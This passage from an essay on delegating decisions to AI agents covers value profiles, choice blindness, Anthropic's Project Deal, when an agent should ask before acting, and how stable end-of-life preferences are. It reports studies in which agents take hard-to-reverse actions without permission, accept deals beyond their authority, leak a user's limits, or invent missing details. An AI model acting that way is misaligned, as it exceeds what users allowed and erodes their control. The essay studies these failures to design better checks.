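A shorter prompt thus worked better than the full profile, including with a larger commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Part of the gain came from telling the model which values to play down, so selection doesn't explain all of it. The extra training also lowered ratings of the reasoning in the replies. The AI judge gave it 3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for replies with no personal information. Human raters saw a smaller drop, from 4.1 to 3.9.

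When 51 people rated how strongly the replies expressed the selected values on a scale from 1 to 6, the average rose only from 4.44 without personal information to 4.62 with the most relevant values. The correlations between the replies and people's values tended to be lowest for people who put power or achievement first, perhaps because models tend to be cautious and considerate by default.

These results concern the values that advice expresses. Poole and Jahanbakhsh didn't try to predict people's decisions, and they didn't ask the people behind the 152 profiles whether the advice suited them. The profiles were also chosen to be as different as possible, which may have made people easier to tell apart than ordinary users would be. Still, it makes sense to give an agent that is about to book a flight only the file's entries about flights.

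### One hesitant answer, written up twice

The agent could turn Ines's answer about the $60 into a flat rule:

> Prefer the cheapest flight.

Or it could keep the strength of her preference, the conditions, the wording and the date:

> Ines slightly prefers a cheaper flight to one that costs $60 more and saves three hours. She might pay the extra if her father is waiting up for her. We did not discuss emergencies or other amounts. I asked once, on 14 June 2026, "Would you pay $60 more to arrive three hours sooner?" She said, "Probably not. I hate wasting money. If Dad's waiting up for me, then maybe. I don't know."

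The first entry gives the agent a clear instruction to book the eleven-hour journey that saves $40. With the second, the agent has reason to hesitate because Ines was never asked about that trade-off and her father may be waiting up.

The longer entry is almost 400 characters, so only about ten like it would fit within OpenClaw's limit. It also goes against OpenClaw's advice to write directives without dates. One solution is to keep the full entry in a separate file and put a short directive in USER.md that preserves the most important exception: "Ask before choosing between a cheaper and a faster flight when Ines is visiting her father."

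Keeping Ines's own words may not improve the agent's predictions. The simulations in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) used profiles that combined summaries with a log of what each person had said, with instructions for the model to treat this record "as behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy". But when Toubia and colleagues added a summary to a full record, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 67.9%. The better reason to keep her words is so that someone can later check whether the summary is fair.

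None of these studies directly tested whether an agent heeds qualifications like the ones in the longer entry. Ye and colleagues came closest. Some of their profiles included an explicit assessment of how far to trust what the person had said about themselves, and these predicted people's answers no better than profiles that stuck to direct evidence. But the two kinds of profile differed in other ways, and the researchers measured only the accuracy of predictions. A note that Ines was unsure may be useful even if it doesn't improve the agent's guess, as long as it makes the agent ask her.

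Whoever sets up the agent can test this without taking up any of her time. They can invent 20 bookings, with her father waiting up in half of them, and run the agent on each one several times with each version of the entry. If the longer entry works, the agent should ask or choose the faster flight more often when her father is waiting, and keep booking cheap flights when he isn't. If it buys the cheapest ticket equally often with both versions, the qualifications are having no effect, and the exception needs to be a separate instruction.

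## Having the person check the profile

Once the agent has written Ines's profile, it can ask her to check it. Her approval is good evidence that the profile is accurate only if she would usually have objected to a wrong entry. In several experiments, researchers secretly changed people's answers, and the people often did not object.

### Failing to notice a swapped answer

*Choice blindness* means failing to notice that one's recorded choice has been swapped for another. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes a 2005 experiment in which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated it. Participants looked at photographs of two women's faces, picked the more attractive one, and explained their choice while holding the picture. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants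 missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same trick with moral opinions, which matter more to most people than which of two strangers is more attractive. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One statement was that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. It was printed on a lightly glued slip of paper that came off when the participant turned the page over. The slip had covered the same statement with "permitted" in place of "forbidden", so anyone who had agreed with a ban now appeared to support surveillance.

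Participants then read three of the statements aloud, two of them reversed, and explained their ratings. Before they explained, the experimenter summed up each answer with a question such as "so you do agree that...?", much as an agent might read a profile back to its user. For only 47% of the reversals did participants either correct the answer or say afterwards that something had felt wrong. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

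Many of these people had expressed firm opinions. The reversals they missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points, and they missed 31% of reversals even when their original rating was a 1 or a 9. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than the rest.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found even less resistance when the material was unfamiliar. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI replies and chose the better one in each pair. They then explained ten of their choices, each on a new page that showed only one reply. On four of those pages, the reply shown was the one they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed every swap they were shown.

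Many participants gave reasons for choices they had never made. One had picked a reply explaining how Lucifer came to be called the morning star. The page showed the other reply as their choice, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

The 91% probably overstates how many swaps people failed to notice. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that they hadn't chosen that reply, so a complaint about the reply's quality didn't count. Some explanations matched the reply the person had originally picked, and nine people who hadn't objected to any swap described the trick in a final questionnaire. But an agent will act on any entry Ines lets stand, including one that struck her as odd.

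### How far this applies to a profile

Ines would probably catch more errors than Wu's participants did. She knows her own life, while they had read each reply only once. Many of the pairs they judged may also have been close calls, since their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. The agent can also ask Ines to look for mistakes, whereas people in these experiments had to explain an answer, which encourages them to assume the record is correct.

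Still, familiarity may help less than it seems. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found that self-relevance made no difference in those age groups. Errors in a profile are also usually subtler than a reversal. A missing exception, such as the one for her father, is easy to overlook.

Suppose three of the 20 entries in her profile are wrong, as the earlier calculation suggested for a single interview. If she catches 47% of errors, about 1.6 wrong entries will remain after she approves the profile. If she catches only 9%, about 2.7 will remain. Entries that record what she said on an unusual day may be the hardest to catch, because she will remember saying those things.

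### When people help to write the profile

People who help write their own profiles might spot the faults in them. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in the UK, using agents meant to answer questions about home energy on their behalf. GPT-5 first turned each person's survey answers into a description. In an interview of about an hour, the person corrected the description, answered up to three test questions and compared the agent's answers with their own. If an answer was far off, Fell revised the description and, if there was time, tested it again.

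Ten of the 12 later strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. One somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed.

The participants and their agents also separately answered questions about five new scenarios. Some agents took the same side as their person on every scenario where Fell compared sides, while others almost never did. In only one case, one of the two strongly supported what the other strongly opposed, but milder disagreements were common.

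The agents were more decisive than the people, and their answers varied less. Some people chose "neither support nor oppose", but no agent did, and the agents were more likely to answer "strongly". When asked what discount they wanted on a local school's spare solar power, people gave widely varying figures, while the agents' figures clustered around the middle of the scale. One scenario was a proposal to slow electric car charging when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent was in favor and the person against. People worried that they might need the car urgently. The interviews hadn't covered cars, and the agents mostly talked about the benefits to the grid.

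Twelve people are too few to show how often such agents go wrong, and Fell presents the counts only as patterns in this group. All the agents also used the same model. Some mismatches may have come from the people, who answered each question once and had probably never thought about most of them. But their wavering alone wouldn't explain why the agents never chose the neutral option.

The participants' high ratings make more sense given that they hadn't seen their agents' answers to the new questions. They had seen only the answers to the test questions, which Fell had used to correct the agents. Some had also preferred their agent's answer to their own or changed their mind after reading it. Fell suggests that the *Barnum effect*, people's tendency to accept a general description as a personal one, played a part too. The agents did best on questions where a description of the individual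 mattered least because most people agreed, but a participant who saw only one agent couldn't have known that.

### Comparing a model's reading with one's own answers

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with an AI companion about everyday life over several weeks. The participants, all in their twenties and recruited through personal and professional networks, also completed the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. A model filled in the same questionnaire for them based on the chats, so they could compare its answers with their own.

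The model gave exactly the same answer as the person 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. On a six-point scale, random guessing would be exactly right 17% of the time and within one point at most half the time. The model's answers therefore reflected something about these people, but more than a third of the answers were off by two points or more.

Participants then saw two unlabeled charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one based on the model's, and chose the one they thought described them better. Fifteen chose their own and five chose the model's. If everyone had picked at random, at least 15 would have chosen their own only about 2% of the time, so the participants as a group could tell the difference.

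The five who preferred the model's chart may have been right, since questionnaires also measure values imperfectly. One realized she had misread some of the questions, and another said she tends to pick answers in the middle.

After the labels were revealed, participants could read the model's reason for each answer. They found the model most convincing when it got the strength of a value right and drew on details of their lives. One was impressed that it had rated his concern for national security 5 rather than 6 because he had also talked about the horrors of war.

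Participants objected when the model exaggerated or relied on thin evidence. One man had rated his desire for power over others at 2, but the model rated it at 5, partly because he liked to "psychoanalyze" the chatbot. Another had rated his desire for wealth at 5, but the model rated it at 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab.

The reasons could also be too persuasive. One participant had rated his country's security 5, but the model gave it 2 because he had never brought it up. When he read the model's reason, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up a value he held because the explanation was fluent. Ines should therefore judge each entry before she reads the agent's reasons for it.

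### Predicting choices the writer never saw

The most direct check is to test how well the profile predicts Ines's choices, which doesn't require her to judge the profile herself. Before the agent writes it, she makes 40 choices between realistic pairs of flights. The agent uses 20 of them to write the profile and sets the other 20 aside. A separate copy of the model then reads only the profile and predicts the 20 choices it hasn't seen. Ines has to choose before she sees any predictions, or she may adopt them, as some of Fell's participants did.

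The score is the number of answers the model predicts correctly from her profile, and the baseline is the number it predicts correctly from a generic description of a traveler. Suppose it gets 16 of 20 right with her profile and 12 with the generic description. If she gives her usual answer 85% of the time, a perfect profile would average 17, so 16 is close to the most that can be expected.

The tester checks whether her profile's lead over the generic description could be luck by looking only at the choices where exactly one of the two predictions was right. Suppose there were six such choices, and her profile was right on five. If the two descriptions were equally good, her profile would win at least five out of six about 11% of the time (7/64). The result is encouraging, but more choices would make it more convincing.

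Some of the choices set aside should involve situations the interview didn't cover, and the tester should score them separately. In Fell's study, the questions about car charging revealed faults that hadn't shown up in the interviews. A profile that gets nine out of ten ordinary trips and five out of ten emergencies right scores 70% overall but is no guide to emergencies.

Toubia and colleagues, among others, have used held-back answers to compare ways of simulating large groups of people. Their study did not test the proposal here, which is to use 20 choices to decide whether one person's profile is good enough.

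### Planting false statements

The agent can test how reliable Ines's approval is by measuring how well she spots errors. It makes a test copy of her profile, replaces four of the 20 entries with false ones, and asks her to mark whatever is wrong. It should tell her that it has planted some errors, but not how many or where.

Her catch rate, *h*, is the share of planted errors that she marks. If the other entries contain *m* real errors and she is equally good at spotting those, she will miss about

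*m* × (1 − *h*)

If she marks three of the four planted errors, *h* is 0.75, and she would probably miss about one real error in four. The tester should separately count the entries she marks that were not planted. Those may be real errors, but if she marks nearly everything, a high catch rate is weak evidence that she can spot errors.

Four planted errors give only a rough estimate of the share of errors a person catches. Someone who catches half of all errors would still find all four about 6% of the time. The test is better at detecting inattentive reading, since someone who catches 80% of errors would almost never miss all four.

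The planted errors should resemble the mistakes a profile writer makes, such as leaving out the exception for Ines's father or turning "slightly prefers" into "always chooses". If the agent plants only statements that reverse her values, it will overestimate how well Ines spots subtler errors. Some of the false entries should be flattering, because several of Fell's participants were torn between enjoying a positive description and correcting it.

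If Ines misses a planted error, that doesn't prove she lacks the value. Hall and colleagues were reluctant to treat choice blindness as a sign that an attitude isn't real, since that would imply that about half of Swedes have no settled views on the most prominent moral issues of the day.

The agent must never act on the test copy, and it should show Ines every planted error as soon as she finishes. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people sometimes come to like a swapped-in option more. Wu also cites an experiment in which secretly reversing people's political answers shifted their voting intentions.

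This check is also a proposal. The survey by Hall and colleagues shows that researchers can measure how many false statements people catch, but it didn't test whether that catch rate predicts how many real errors remain in a profile.

### Choosing between rival profiles

Ines may accept her profile because it would suit almost anyone. To test this, the agent can show it to her next to another profile, without labels, and ask which is hers. A single correct pick could easily be luck. But if the agent splits the profile into five topics and pairs each with an alternative, her chance of guessing all five correctly is only 1 in 32, or about 3%.

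A comparison is necessary because people partly agree even with descriptions that aren't based on them. In another part of the study by Yun and colleagues, participants rated AI-written answers to questions about their views and lives from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Answers based on their chats averaged between 4.8 and 5.0, depending on the question. Answers based on randomly generated values averaged between 3.4 and 3.7, near the middle of the scale. Ines could therefore call her profile "somewhat like me" even if it contained nothing specific to her.

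The rival profile determines what the test can show. A profile with the opposite values is too easy to reject, and most of Yun and colleagues' participants recognized such answers without labels. A profile of someone with a similar age, income and family tests whether hers captures anything personal. A copy of her own profile that values her time at $15 an hour instead of $33 tests only that entry. The rivals should match hers in length, tone and flattery, and the agent should remove identifying facts, such as her father's name.

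This check has the most direct evidence of the three, because Yun and colleagues tested a blind choice between charts of the same person's values. They did not test whether the chart people chose better predicted their decisions. People could also choose a rival profile because it is better written. Several of Fell's participants liked their agents' answers partly because the agents had put things better than the participants could.

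If Ines picks one profile but the other predicts her held-back choices better, the agent should show her the bookings where the two differ. She may prefer a profile that describes how she would like to travel, and she can tell the agent to follow it. Otherwise, the agent should use the profile that better predicted her choices.

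## Deciding how much the agent may do on the strength of the profile

Even if a profile passes these checks, somebody has to decide which actions the agent may take without asking. In December 2025, Anthropic tried the most permissive arrangement for a week. After one short conversation with each employee, AI agents bought and sold the employees' belongings without checking any deal with anyone.

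### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace for 69 volunteers from the company's San Francisco office, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for a separate Claude agent for each person. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, and the volunteers could not intervene.

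Anthropic ran four copies of the market from the same interviews. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants exchanged the goods from only one of the runs, an Opus-only one, and didn't learn which run it was until they had answered a survey about all four.

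In the real run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants rated the deals' fairness close to 4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. They were broadly satisfied with how their agents had represented them, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

The survey also asked people to rank their four sets of purchases and sales from best to worst. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Opus did better by most objective measures. It completed about two more deals per person, and when both models sold the same item, Opus got $3.64 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet only 17 of the 28 ranked their Opus result higher. That is not significantly different from an even split, although with so few people, even 19 of 28 would not have been. Satisfaction therefore seems a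 weak check on an agent, since people can be content with a result without knowing that a better one was available.

Instructions about negotiating style made no clear difference. Sellers who had asked for an aggressive agent got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in the interview. Once Anthropic allowed for this, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on sellers' prices. They also had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid. A wrong entry about style would probably have cost people little in this market, but a wrong asking price could have cost them more, and people often construct such figures while answering.

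One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic notes that a person probably wouldn't have made that purchase twice, but that the agent had found something he demonstrably liked. Asking him before the purchase would have prevented the mistake, whereas repeating the interview would have helped only if somebody had asked what he already owned.

The pilot is good evidence that a ten-minute interview can be enough for an agent to trade inexpensive goods to its user's satisfaction. It did not test whether the interviews recorded stable preferences. Anthropic interviewed each person once and used the same answers in all four runs, so it could not tell from the results whether anyone would have named different prices on another day. Anthropic also didn't have people make the trades themselves for comparison. The participants were volunteers from an AI company,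 spending money the company had given them. Anthropic states in a footnote that the setup does not reflect how it thinks agents should be deployed.

A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), came closer to measuring what a short interview captures. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read. They also ranked ten books, and their agent's ranking agreed with theirs on 61% of the 45 pairs, about five more pairs than guessing would get. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, and people might not have repeated their own rankings perfectly. But the agents' book market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their users, rather than because they traded badly.

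### One answer, a hundred decisions

Suppose that Ines prefers a direct flight, A, to a cheaper one, B, on 85% of occasions, and that her agent makes 100 such choices for her. If she says A in the interview, the agent always books A and departs from what she would have chosen about 15 times. If the interview happens to fall on a day when she prefers B, it departs from her choice about 85 times. The average over many possible interviews is

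0.85 × 15 + 0.15 × 85 = 25.5

No individual user gets that average. Most get about 15 departures, while about one in seven gets about 85.

The bad case comes from reusing the answer. Suppose the agent instead asked Ines a week before each booking, and an unusual answer didn't make an unusual preference on the day of the booking any more or less likely. Each choice would then differ from hers with probability 2 × 0.85 × 0.15, so the agent would again depart from her choices an average of 25.5 times in 100. But for about 95% of people, the number would be between 17 and 34. Saving one answer leaves the average number of errors unchanged but concentrates them on the people whose interview fell on an unusual day. If Ines books for herself on such a day, she makes one unusual booking, but an agent using an answer she gave that day can repeat the booking for as long as the entry stays in the file.

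How bad this is depends on why Ines's choices vary. If she would always regret choosing B, an agent told A does better than she does, and an agent told B always makes the choice she would regret. If she picks B when money is short, B is the right choice on those days, and an agent with either instruction will sometimes be wrong because the profile leaves out the condition.

A company with 1,000 users like Ines would find that its agents matched them 74.5% of the time on average, and could easily overlook the 150 or so whose agents were usually wrong. Asking on three separate days and saving the majority answer would reduce the chance of having such an agent from about one in seven to one in 16. All these figures assume that each user's underlying preference stays the same, and predictions may get worse as an answer ages.

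The damage also depends on how soon somebody notices the error. Ines would probably complain after two or three bad flights, but she might never learn that the agent had been declining invitations she would have accepted. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of 152 incidents, counts 38 in which an error affected later actions or other people before anyone noticed it. In one incident, a coding agent from the company Lovable wrote an access check backwards, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went out with this flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. This was a programming mistake unrelated to anyone's values, but a wrong entry in a profile can likewise affect everything the agent does with it.

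### When the agent should ask first

The agent should ask before acting when

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the action isn't what Ines would want at that moment, *L* is what a wrong action would cost her, and *c* is the cost of interrupting her. The approach is not new. Eric Horvitz argued in 1999 for weighing the options this way when software has to choose between acting and involving its user, as Wang, Liu and Wang recount in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026).

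In this example, *p* is 25.5% for an answer recorded once, not 15%, because either the interview or the booking could fall on an unusual day. Suppose a question takes Ines two minutes and interrupts her work. At $33 an hour, her time costs about $1.10, so $2 is a reasonable figure for *c* once the interruption is included.

| Action | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve a fare with free cancellation | $3 (five minutes to cancel) | $0.77 | Act, then tell her |
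| Buy a nonrefundable ticket that is three hours slower and $60 cheaper | $39 ($99 of her time, less $60) | $10 | Ask |
| Buy a $400 nonrefundable ticket that is useless to her if wrong | $400 | $102 | Ask |

The agent should buy the $400 ticket without asking only if it would be wrong less than 0.5% of the time ($2 / $400). People in the kidney studies weren't that consistent even on the easy pairs, so better interviewing is unlikely to justify making irreversible purchases of this size without asking. The agent should usually ask first, however good the profile is.

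Under the rule, the agent also seldom needs to ask about close calls. If the faster flight costs $95 more and saves Ines $99 worth of time, the wrong choice costs her only $4. Even if the agent guesses at random, the expected loss is $2, so a question is hardly worth her time. When the loss falls on other people, such as her brothers, *L* should include it.

Free cancellation saves Ines from paying for the agent's error only if she finds out in time. If she has a day to cancel but doesn't read the agent's message until the weekend, she loses the full price of the ticket.

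Her answer may also be wrong. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) includes this possibility in a calculation about a robot that has to repair a fault. The robot loses 1 unit for a repair, another 10 if the repair is wrong, and 3 for asking a question. The person asked is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right 40% of the time, it expects to lose 7.0 units by acting and 5.4 by asking, so it should ask. If its diagnosis is right 80% of the time, the figures are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The expected losses are equal when its diagnosis is right 59% of the time. That threshold rises to 82% if the loss for asking is only 1 unit, and if the loss is 10, the robot should never ask.

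These thresholds refer to the robot's own accuracy, so a robot that diagnoses poorly should ask even if a more accurate method exists. Ines's agent can estimate its accuracy from the choices it set aside to check the profile.

Suppose that *h* is the share of wrong proposals that Ines catches when the agent asks her to approve them, and that she never rejects a good one. Asking then prevents only that share of the loss, and the rule becomes

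*h* × *p* × *L* > *c*

If she catches 47% of errors, the rate at which people detected reversed survey answers, asking her about the $400 ticket is still worth about $48. But for an error that would cost her $15, the benefit of asking falls from $3.83 to $1.80, which is less than the $2 it costs to ask. The 47% is only an illustration, because approving a proposal on a screen is a different task from explaining a survey answer.

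The rule can miss a loss that builds up if the agent applies it to one booking at a time. If each wrong choice costs Ines $5, the expected loss per booking is about $1.28, so the agent never asks. Over 100 bookings, it goes against her preference an average of 10.5 more times than it would have if it had recorded her usual answer, and those extra wrong choices cost her $52.50. Asking on two more days before relying on the answer would cost about $4 and save her about $31 on average. The agent should therefore compare the cost of a question with the losses across all the decisions that the answer will govern.

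Many developers will not have good estimates of *p* and *L*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests simpler criteria: whether the action is reversible, how far its effects reach, how sure the agent is of what the user meant, how much the action costs, and whether the agent has done it before in that context. It recommends always requiring approval for irreversible actions such as deleting files, sending emails and making purchases. This would produce some unnecessary questions about $3 purchases, but it is a sensible default for a new agent.

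Asking first also lets people approve actions themselves, which the calculation doesn't account for. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students used a general-purpose agent for five tasks and generally rated its work as successful. Many still regretted that it had acted without their approval, especially when it dealt with email. Even when they had explicitly requested an action, they expected to approve the last step separately. The researchers call this *delegation regret*. Ines may therefore want to be asked about some actions even if the agent is certain to choose correctly, and the interview should include a question about which ones.

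### Agents that ask too little or too much

Current agents don't reliably follow a rule like this, and evidence from 2026 suggests that asking permission too rarely is the more serious failure. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect. Of the 6,623 failures it found, 276 (4.2%) involved an agent taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without permission, and 81 (1.2%) involved an agent asking when it should have gone ahead.

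These percentages don't show how common either failure is, because people are more likely to post about a deleted file than about a needless question. The researchers then asked 73 experienced users about the same kinds of failure and found almost no relationship between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many of these users had experienced it.

The users' ratings are more informative about harm. They gave unnecessary questions an average severity of 1.93 out of 5, among the mildest of the 23 kinds of failure. Acting without permission was among the failures they considered more serious and harder to notice. Across all 23 kinds, people expected more severe failures to be harder to notice (severity and ease of noticing had a correlation of −0.61). Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, and some were imagining a failure they had never experienced. Still, users see an unnecessary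 question immediately but may not notice an unauthorized action, which is a reason to make a new agent ask too often at first.

Models have tended to err in the other direction. According to *AgentAbstain* (2026), ten language models consistently asked for too little clarification on one benchmark, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. On another, agents tended to make up missing details instead of asking for them. These tests used requests with missing or ambiguous information. A values profile could make the problem harder to spot, because it gives the agent something to fill the gap with. An agent that reads "Prefer the cheapest flight" has no obvious gap to ask about, even if Ines said it only once and hesitated.

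Telling a model to ask more doesn't necessarily help. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models given only instructions either asked for clarification on every query or asked questions too vague to bring out the missing information. Li and colleagues got better results by training a model, rewarding it for asking when a query was ambiguous and for asking questions whose answers made the correct response more likely. They tested it on factual questions, which have a correct answer to train on, whereas Ines's trade-offs may not have one.

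*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested whether agents follow an explicit instruction to ask. In simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds and bills, the agent could accept a good offer on its own, had to refuse any offer below a limit, and had to ask about anything in between. A profile can use the same structure, as in the earlier example where the agent asks Ines only if saving three hours costs between $40 and $120 extra.

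Across 17 models, agents accepted an in-between offer without asking, or shared a document that needed permission, in 2% to 23% of negotiations. When the simulated user tightened the limit partway through, 13% of the agreements reached afterward met only the old limit. Overall, 48% of agreements broke at least one duty of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. A count of completed deals, like the 186 in Project Deal, is therefore weak evidence that agents did what their users wanted.

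Liu tested only models with openly available weights, mostly small ones with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger commercial models may do better. On the one model for which Liu tried remedies, a software check on binding actions prevented nearly all unauthorized agreements. Neither the check nor a checklist of duties in the instructions clearly improved the overall results, partly because the check couldn't stop the agent from revealing its user's limit to the other side. Still, if Ines wants to approve every purchase over $100, the safest place for that rule is in the payment software, where the agent can't overlook it.

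### The cost of asking

People delegate tasks to save time, so an agent that asks about everything defeats the purpose. Anthropic's own staff already have this problem. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions there come from agents waiting for a person. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their agents produce. Few people run as many agents, but each question probably becomes more burdensome as the number of questions rises, and somebody who gets 40 requests a day may start approving them unread. In the formula, *c* would rise and *h* would fall.

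The objection is strong against asking every time, but much weaker against asking selectively. If a quarter of Ines's flights fall in the $40 to $120 range, the agent asks about 25 bookings in 100. At two minutes each, that takes her 50 minutes instead of 200. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes restricting questions further, to those whose answers are likely both to reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and to improve what the agent does next. The agent then wouldn't ask Ines what an hour is worth to her when one flight is clearly better whatever her answer.

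The timing of a question also affects how much it disrupts the person and delays the work. Wang and colleagues model several agents that share one person's attention, with separate penalties for notifying the person, getting an answer and leaving a task waiting. An agent with other work left can do better by asking earlier, because the person can answer while it continues. Ines's agent could ask how late she is willing to arrive as soon as it starts comparing flights, so that it doesn't have to stop at the checkout and wait for her answer. In simulations, a policy that accounted for how the agents' questions delayed each other reduced the total penalty by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three common rules for deciding when to ask.

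Sometimes the agent can find the answer without asking. In the same model, let *r* be the probability that the answer is somewhere in the person's records, and *s* the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

*rs*(1 − *s*)ᵏ / (1 − *r* + *r*(1 − *s*)ᵏ)

If *r* and *s* are both 0.5, this probability falls from 25% on the first search to 17% after one failure and 10% after two, so the agent should soon stop searching and ask. Wang and colleagues assume that whatever the agent finds is correct. That is reasonable for a passport number, but an old email in which Ines chose the cheapest flight may not reflect what she usually prefers.

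A deeper objection is that every question the agent asks is another attempt to elicit Ines's values, as the interview was. "Shall I book the cheap one as usual?" gives her a default and a reason to agree, so her "yes" may depend on the wording as much as any of her interview answers did.

But a question about a real booking has an advantage over the interview, because Ines knows which trip it is for and can see the actual options. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants said they often didn't specify preferences, such as which brand of toothpaste to buy, until they saw what the agent was doing. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help people construct preferences as well as elicit them. If Ines has no settled view, a good question gives her what she needs to form one, and the agent should not treat her answer as a view she already held.

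The agent can reduce its influence by describing both flights with the same facts, putting them in random order and leaving out any recommendation:

> One flight costs $240 and arrives at 6 p.m. The other costs $180 and arrives at 9 p.m. Neither is refundable. Which should I book for this trip?

Her reply authorizes one booking. If the agent turns it into a rule, "Prefer the faster flight", it will again apply one day's answer to every later trip.

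## Deciding when to ask again and which answer to follow

An agent that treats each reply as permission for one booking still relies on older entries in the profile, and sooner or later one of them will be out of date. Doctors have had this problem for decades with living wills, documents in which people record what medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. Others apply these documents, sometimes many years later. Living wills have a longer research record than any other practice in which people record their preferences once and someone else acts on them.

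### How long choices about treatment last

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found 24 studies with enough data to show how often preferences for care near death held over time. In 17 of them, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. The studies differed too much in their methods and intervals for a meaningful average. Preferences were generally more stable among seriously ill people than among older adults without a serious illness, and more stable among people who had more education or had already planned their care.

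In 2003, Peter Ditto and colleagues reported a study in which 332 older adults said whether they would want each of four treatments in nine imagined illnesses, then answered again one and two years later. Their preferences were moderately stable and changed least for the mildest and most serious illnesses. Similarly, people in the kidney studies changed their answers least when the choice was easy.

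Both teams found that refusals of treatment were more stable than requests for it, but this could partly be because refusals were more common. Suppose 85% of all answers are refusals and people answer at random in that proportion. They will repeat 85% of their refusals and only 15% of their requests, although neither reflects a firm view. An agent therefore shouldn't assume that an entry beginning with "Never" is more durable than one beginning with "Prefer".

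A newer review seems to contradict the older one. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, covered 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed a goal or preference. But Murali and colleagues counted anyone who changed at least once, and that count rises with the number of interviews even if nobody changes their mind. If a person gives their usual answer 85% of the time, the probability of at least one differing answer in *n* interviews is

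1 − 0.85ⁿ − 0.15ⁿ

This is 26% for two interviews, 38% for three and 56% for five. Among the 15 better studies, each additional interview was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients who changed. Murali and colleagues take this as a sign that preferences are highly dynamic, but ordinary wavering would also produce a rise.

Some preferences changed with patients' circumstances, so wavering doesn't explain every change. Health, mood and understanding of the illness predicted change in several studies. For example, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home, and those who misjudged their prognosis were more likely to switch to aggressive treatment. Having no clear preference at the start also predicted change.

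Some of these changes reverse. Fagerlin and Schneider (2004), in *Enough*, describe a study in which people wanted less life-sustaining treatment after a hospital stay, but wanted almost as much as before within three to six months. In another study, 18 pregnant women mostly hoped to avoid anesthesia, shifted towards pain relief during active labor, and after the birth again preferred to avoid anesthesia next time. An interviewer who saw them only during labor would have recorded a preference they didn't hold before or afterwards, though it was the one that mattered at the time.

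### Changes that people don't notice

People may not keep their own records up to date, because they often don't notice when their preferences change. In a 2008 study by Stefanie Sharman and colleagues, older adults said which treatments they would want, then a year later answered again and tried to recall their first answers. When an answer had changed, they wrongly remembered the original as matching the new one about three-quarters of the time.

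This makes it hard to interpret surveys that ask people whether they have changed. In *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018) followed Dutch people with advance directives (living wills and similar documents) for six years. After a major life event, about 97% said their views had stayed the same or grown stronger, but some may have changed without realizing it. If the agent asks Ines "Is your profile still right?", she too may say yes because she hasn't noticed a change.

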